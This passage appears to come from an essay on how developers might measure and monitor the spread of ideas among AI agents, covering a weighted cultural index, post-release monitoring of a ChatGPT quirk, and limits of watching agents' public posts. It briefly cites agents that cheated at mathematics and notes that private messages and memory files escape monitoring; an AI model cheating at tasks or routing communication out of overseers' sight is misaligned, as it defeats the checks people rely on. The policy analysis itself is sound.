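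Developers could publish measurements of spread without having to set a limit on it. A company that wanted agents to read messages from outsiders could pick a model that seldom relays what it reads, or keep those agents apart from the rest. The figures would be useful even if the developer couldn't improve them. But readers might treat a result from one test network as a fixed property of the model, and developers might train on the published test until its results no longer predicted much about real use.

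Sahoo's proposed reporting scheme shows another difficulty. It would combine four measures of people's role in culture into one index:

$$\text{index} = w_p\pi_p + w_s\pi_s + w_r\pi_r + w_d\pi_d.$$

The *π*s stand for the share of popular works made mainly by people, the share of distribution decisions made by people, how much contact people have with each other rather than with AI, and the diversity of AI output. The weights *w* add up to 1. With equal weights, a fall of 20 points in the first measure lowers the index by only 5 points, so a large change in one measure can be hard to see in the total. Sahoo deals with this by requiring a review whenever any single measure falls too far within a year, which brings back a threshold. The index also tracks how much culture AI produces and controls, so a model could score badly even if no one repeated anything it wrote.

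Monitoring after release needs no forecast, and it covers ideas that no tester thought of. OpenAI used it to find ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, after users complained that the model had become oddly familiar and a safety researcher suggested checking for goblins. OpenAI first saw the increase in mentions in November 2025 but didn't retire the Nerdy personality until March 2026. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against it in its coding tool.

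A delay of several months is acceptable with goblins, but too long when agents copy each other within hours. According to Clark, the Google DeepMind paper on agents that cheated at mathematics suggests giving agents shared communication infrastructure, which would make the agents easier to observe and control. Monitoring public posts would cover less. Li's timing method needed at least five posts per agent, which only about 18% of the agents in the Moltbook data had, and it didn't cover private messages or memory files.

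A developer can combine these policies. Measurements taken before release would give monitors a baseline for normal spread, and ideas that spread in real use could be added to the next round of tests.
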